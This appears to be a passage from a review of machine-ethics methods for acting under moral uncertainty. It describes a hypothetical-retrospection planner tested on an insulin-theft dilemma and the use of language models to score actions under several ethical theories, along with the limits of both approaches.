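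The agent compares policies using what the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson calls hypothetical retrospection, which means considering how a decision would look after each possible outcome. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, one can object afterwards that it gave up a good chance of saving people. If it researches the drug and fails, there is no such objection under the same theory, because the risk was worth taking at the time.

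The planner first finds the policies that no other policy beats or equals on every consideration. It then constructs an argument for each policy from each of its possible outcomes. An outcome of another policy counts as an objection if, according to some theory, that outcome is better and the other policy could have been expected to do better. An objection does not count if a higher-ranked theory favours the policy being criticised. The planner calculates each policy's "non-acceptability" by multiplying the probability of each outcome by the number of objections to it and adding up the results. It then picks the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

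Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on a dilemma about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. His next delivery is 200 minutes away. In every ten-minute step, Hal has a 0.6 probability of dying if he has no insulin, and Carla would have a 0.1 probability of dying if he took her insulin.

| Theories and their ranks | What Hal does | Non-acceptability |
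|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare rank equally | Steals the insulin | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare ranks first | Steals the insulin | 0 |
| Carla's welfare ranks first | Waits at home | 0 |
| Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and a ban on stealing rank equally | Steals the insulin | 0.237 |

In another test, the ban allowed stealing with compensation. Hal then left as much money as he could, and non-acceptability was 0.147, down from 0.237. Kolker and colleagues attribute the improvement to the compensation, but this test also ranked Carla's welfare below Hal's, which may explain part of it.

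The method avoids the problem of scale by never comparing the size of one theory's scores with another's. It therefore cannot detect when a case is trivial under one theory and catastrophic under another of the same rank. When theories have equal rank, the number of theories also affects the result. If designers replaced the ban on stealing with two bans that always agreed, the two bans would generate twice as many objections. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by dividing the credence between the two versions, which is not possible here because the method ranks theories without assigning them credences.

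Kolker and colleagues also extend the model to ordinary tasks by limiting how much the agent may spend before reaching its goal. Otherwise, an agent managing a company's investments might give to charity until the company was bankrupt. The insulin problem has only 286 combinations of state and time, and the planner solved each version in under a tenth of a second. But the time and memory required probably grow exponentially, so Kolker and colleagues recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

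### Language models as a source of moral scores

All these methods need someone to write down how each theory scores each action. *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) uses a language model for this instead. An agent first learns its task through ordinary reinforcement learning. The language model then scores the agent's possible actions from the perspectives of consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice. An ethical layer combines the five sets of scores into one, which becomes an extra reward for further training. This way, designers don't have to write an ethical reward for each new task.

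The combination relies on Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for merging evidence from several sources. Its basic rule treats the sources as independent and strengthens whatever they agree on. If five sources each give the first of two actions a 0.6 probability of being the right one, the rule raises that probability to about 0.88, whereas a weighted average would leave it at 0.6. The increase makes sense for independent sources, but here one language model supplies all five perspectives, and a bias in the model could affect them all. Two moral theories may also approve of an action for overlapping reasons, so their agreement isn't the same as repeated evidence about a fact.

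The scores may be unreliable. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) describes research by Albrecht and others in which language models did better than people on ethics datasets but made basic moral errors that people rarely make. The researchers could reverse a model's verdict by rewording a case without changing anything morally important. An agent trained on such scores might learn to respond to the wording of the descriptions the model receives. *Discerning What Matters* also notes that few studies test whether models recognise when they need more information to make an ethical judgement.

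Training can make a model apply a particular theory more consistently. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) collected 680 ambiguous moral scenarios and added reasoning in the style of utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. It then used reinforcement learning to reward a model both for reaching the decision a theory recommends and for reasoning in that theory's style. On scenarios unlike those in training, the model's alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. Such a model could supply better values for Wᵢ, but designers would still have to choose the credences.

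Language models also tend to express too much confidence in moral dilemmas. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues found that increasing a model's uncertainty brought its choices closer to people's. This may help if credences are meant to reflect how people divide over a dilemma. If they are meant to be degrees of belief in a theory, closer agreement helps only to the extent that people's judgements are evidence of what is right.
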